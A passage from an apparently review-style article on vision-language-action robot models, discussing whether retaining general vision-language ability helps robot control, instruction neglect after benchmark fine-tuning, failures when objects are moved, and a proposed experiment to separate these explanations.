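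In a co-training experiment, Yu and colleagues trained QwenGR00T again with image questions from RoboVQA, a question-answering dataset about robot tasks. Each batch combined 64 robot examples with 32 questions, and the question loss had a weight of 0.1. Average success fell from 10.7% to 8.2%, and success fell in all six suites. The gap is about 3.5 standard errors if the choice of episodes is the only source of noise, but each score comes from a single training run. They suggest that the question data conflicted with learning to act.

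But both models did worse than random choice, so co-training can't have removed understanding that the first model never showed. The co-trained model may have grasped or placed blocks less well, but Yu and colleagues don't report its grasp rate. They also didn't test it on ordinary VQA, so it's unclear whether the RoboVQA data preserved any general ability. The result is evidence that adding question data doesn't automatically teach a robot to act on answers, but it isn't evidence that keeping general abilities harms control.

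Yu and colleagues tried another remedy, ReasoningVLA, which is built from Qwen3-VL-4B and writes a short solution naming the block to take before it moves. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the example solutions used to train it. Average success rose to 16.0%, still below what a robot with perfect grasping would achieve by choosing blocks at random. They then examined the arithmetic episodes in which the robot grasped a block but failed the task. In 90% of them, the written solution was correct but the robot took a different block, and in only 7% the solution itself was wrong.

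### Do better VLMs make better robots?

If general ability helps a robot, a stronger VLM should be a better starting point for a VLA. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLM4VLA* with nine VLMs of 1.7 to 31 billion parameters. They added the same special token to each VLM, along with a small network that converts the token's final internal vector into movements. These additions made up less than 1% of each model's weights. They then trained all the weights on robot data, using a single camera image as the visual input and the same settings for every model in a given environment.

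The table shows six of the nine. The CALVIN score is the average number of tasks the robot completes in a row, out of five. The other scores are success rates. The LIBERO column uses only the suite with the longest tasks.

| Original VLM | CALVIN | SimplerEnv | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
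| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| Kosmos-2 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |

Kosmos-2, the smallest model and the worst on CALVIN, was the best on SimplerEnv and second best on LIBERO. Across all nine VLMs, the correlation between general scores and robot scores was 0.84 on CALVIN, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO. With only nine models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only the CALVIN correlation meets that threshold.

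Even that correlation is shaky. Zhang and colleagues averaged 18 tests for each Qwen model but only four for the PaliGemma models and one for Kosmos-2, and then lowered the scores of these three models to allow for the narrower range of tests. The correlation may reflect little more than a difference between the Qwen family and the rest. The weak correlations are also uncertain, because each SimplerEnv score comes from 96 attempts and has a standard error of about 5 points, which could hide a modest relationship.

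When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B from random weights instead of pretrained ones, its CALVIN score fell from 3.86 to 1.38 and its SimplerEnv success rate from 48.0% to 15.8%. Starting from a pretrained VLM therefore helps a robot model greatly, but VLMs with higher test scores aren't reliably better starting points.

Additional training on questions about robots didn't help either. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions drawn from real robot recordings, which improved its performance on such questions by 60%. The VLA they then built from it scored 3.76 on CALVIN, slightly below the 3.86 of the VLA built from the original model. Other VLMs with additional training in pointing, spatial judgement or image generation also scored at or slightly below their baselines. The smallest drop for the 7-billion-parameter model came from a training mixture that included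 general questions.

Question answering and robot control seem to need different features from the image encoder. Freezing the encoder cut PaliGemma's CALVIN score from 3.51 to 0.50, while freezing the word embeddings, which turn words into vectors, made almost no difference. Even on photographs of real robots, the visual features that suit question answering weren't enough for control. This may be one reason the frozen VLMs in the *UAM* experiments controlled robots so poorly.

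These experiments measured general ability only before robot training. All nine models then trained on robot data alone, so many of them may have lost the abilities that the general scores measured. The comparison tests whether starting with stronger general abilities helps, but not whether keeping them would have helped more.

### How a robot stops using its instructions

A robot can also ignore language, as Driess and colleagues suspected, if each scene in its recordings always shows the same task. In that case,

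p(action | image, instruction) = p(action | image)

When the scene alone determines the task, a model that ignores the instruction can reach the same loss as one that uses it. Now suppose a scene contains a bell and a stapler, and the robot rings the bell in half the recordings and presses the stapler in the other half. A model that ignores the instruction can at best give each action a probability of one half, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to its loss on each recording. Training therefore favours a model that uses the instruction.

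Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, use the term "VLA-to-VA degradation" for a model's drift towards connecting vision to action without using language. They attribute it to fine-tuning on a narrow benchmark, where a few layouts and phrasings recur and the test scenes look like the training scenes, so a robot can score well by recognizing the scene. Their own model combines a 4-billion-parameter Qwen VLM with a flow-matching action expert and was trained on about 38,100 hours of manipulation data.

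In their test, RoboTwin-IF, the correct action depends on the instruction. In one set of tasks, a bell, a stapler and one or two other objects are on the table, and the robot has to ring, press or lift as instructed. All the phrasings are new. Qwen-RobotManip averaged 72.2% over five sets of tasks. π0.5 averaged 47.4% (the paper prints 49.6%, which doesn't match its five scores). A robot model from the StarVLA toolkit averaged only 29.4%, even though it had beaten π0.5 on the ordinary RoboTwin tasks by 85.7% to 82.7%.

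Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to keep other data in the mixture during the final fine-tuning. When they trained only on the target benchmark, the RoboTwin-IF score rose to a peak and then declined. Making image-and-text data 10% of the mixture reduced the decline. When they also took three quarters of the robot data from other simulators and similar real robots, the score kept rising. The best version reached 75.8%, compared with 71.6% for benchmark-only training. Judging by the scores, each set of tasks probably had about 100 episodes, in which case the 4-point gain would be about 1.5 standard errors. The change from a declining score to a rising one is stronger evidence than this gain.

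The remedy depends on a shared format for movements. Qwen-RobotManip describes each movement as the camera sees it, so similar-looking movements have similar numbers on different robots. Without this format, the score was 35.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0% with the mixed data. Mixing in recordings from incompatible robots could therefore make a model perform much worse.

*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) tests for instruction neglect in a LIBERO suite whose ten tasks share a single scene. In each episode, the team gave the robot the instruction for a different task from the one the benchmark intended. Every model they tested carried out the requested task in 76% to 99% of episodes and never the original one. The loss argument predicts this result, since a model needs the instruction to tell which of the ten tasks to do.

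A model can follow instructions without understanding language robustly. When Ide and colleagues added two neutral words to the normal instructions in that suite, success fell by 62 points for SmolVLA, a small VLA, and by 51 for a further-trained version. Other models barely reacted to random extra words in a similar test. This sensitivity also affects results on LIBERO-Plus, which adds strings such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" to most of its instructions. Removing the strings raised one SmolVLA model's success rate from 7.3% to 59.0% on one suite and changed the rates of the eight models outside the SmolVLA family by at most 8.2 points.

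### Failure when the object moves

Fine-tuning on a benchmark can also damage a skill unrelated to language. In six of the ten tasks in LIBERO's object suite, the target object always starts in exactly the same place. Ide and colleagues moved it by 4 to 12 centimetres. Some of the new positions might be impossible to reach, so they kept only those where a separate reference VLA succeeded at least 75% of the time. They call another model's success rate at these positions its reference-selected success.

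Under the same settings, π0.5 and X-VLA both succeeded in about 98% of the standard episodes. At the reference-selected positions, π0.5 succeeded in 89.5% and X-VLA in 22.1%. When Ide and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 further on single tasks, its score on one of them stayed at 100.0% in the standard test but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% at the reference-selected positions. Scores at those positions also fell in every other combination of task and training recipe they tried. The average drop was smaller, at 6.6 points, when they trained on the benchmark's own human demonstrations.

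A model could keep all its VQA ability and still fail in this way, because the loss concerns where an object is, not what it is called. Reference-selected success should therefore supplement a retention test, not replace it. The standard robot score does not reveal either loss.

### Why retention and better control might go together

Retained knowledge may make a robot generalize better, or good training may produce both retention and robust control without either causing the other. A model may also keep its knowledge in text but not use it when acting. Kachaev and colleagues point out that success on a robot task combines perception, knowledge, control and the demands of the environment, so a success rate alone can't separate these explanations.

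The main evidence that retained knowledge helps comes from co-training. Fan and colleagues' co-trained model succeeded in 69.4% of attempts in changed scenes, against 10.7% for the action-only version. Yuan and colleagues found that leaving image-and-text data out of pre-training lowered the RoboTwin-IF score from 71.6% to 64.6%. But co-training also supplies varied images, which could make a robot less sensitive to changes in its surroundings whether or not it keeps its general abilities. Yuan and colleagues' mixture also included descriptions of robot scenes and predictions of where a gripper would move next, which are close to extra robot training.

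Their results are mixed on whether the benefit comes from language knowledge or more robust vision. Adding image-and-text data to the final fine-tuning raised success under reworded LIBERO-Plus instructions from 86.9% to 93.9%, but made no difference in RoboTwin scenes with altered lighting, backgrounds and clutter. This suggests that language knowledge helped, since more robust vision should have improved results in the altered scenes too. In pre-training, though, the same kind of data helped slightly more with altered scenes (8.2 points) than with instructions (7.0 points). All these comparisons measured robot success, not the VLM's general scores, so the link to retention is an inference.

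Several results show that keeping general abilities isn't enough to make a model act well. Hancock and colleagues' twin models had similar VQA scores but succeeded in 60% and 30% of attempts at the Pokémon task. Merging PaliGemma's weights back into π0.5 restored most of its question-answering ability and left its LIBERO success about the same, although LIBERO tasks require little general knowledge. In the Act2Answer tests, probes could often find the right answer inside models that placed their cubes at random. The clearest case is ReasoningVLA, which wrote down the correct answer and then picked up the wrong block.

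It is therefore well established that what a model can answer may differ from what it does. The evidence that retained knowledge improves actions is weaker, and I expect any benefit to be limited to tasks that depend on that knowledge. As *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* notes, web data contains no record of forces or contact, so retaining knowledge from it can help a robot choose the right cup but not hold it firmly.

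### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A clean experiment would vary only what a model retains. Researchers could teach a VLM invented names for unfamiliar symbols, then make three copies of it. All three would train on the same robot recordings, in which the symbols never appear, with the same action format, learning rate and number of robot examples.

| Copy | Data mixed into robot training |
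|---|---|
| A | general data, plus questions about the symbols' names |
| B | the same general data, plus questions about the same symbols' colours |
| C | none |

Copies A and B would see the same pictures equally often, but only A would keep practising the symbols' names. Each copy would then be tested on naming the symbols in text, placing a cube on the symbol named in an instruction, and doing ordinary tasks in unfamiliar scenes.

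If A retains more names than B and also places the cube correctly more often, retained knowledge improves action. If A beats B only in text, the knowledge isn't improving the arm's actions. If A and B handle unfamiliar scenes equally well, and both do better than C, the improvement comes from the varied training data, not the memory of any particular fact. The first and third outcomes can occur together, since knowledge might help with named symbols while varied images help with cluttered tables.

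The models must also succeed equally often on the standard tasks, because a clumsy robot would fail the symbol test regardless of what it remembered. If B forgets too few names, the researchers would need a longer run or a weaker mixture to create a difference in retention. They would also need many more attempts than most robot studies use. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385 attempts per model, while 30 attempts per model leave a standard error of 13 points on the difference. Simulation makes that many attempts practical, though each copy would also need several training runs.
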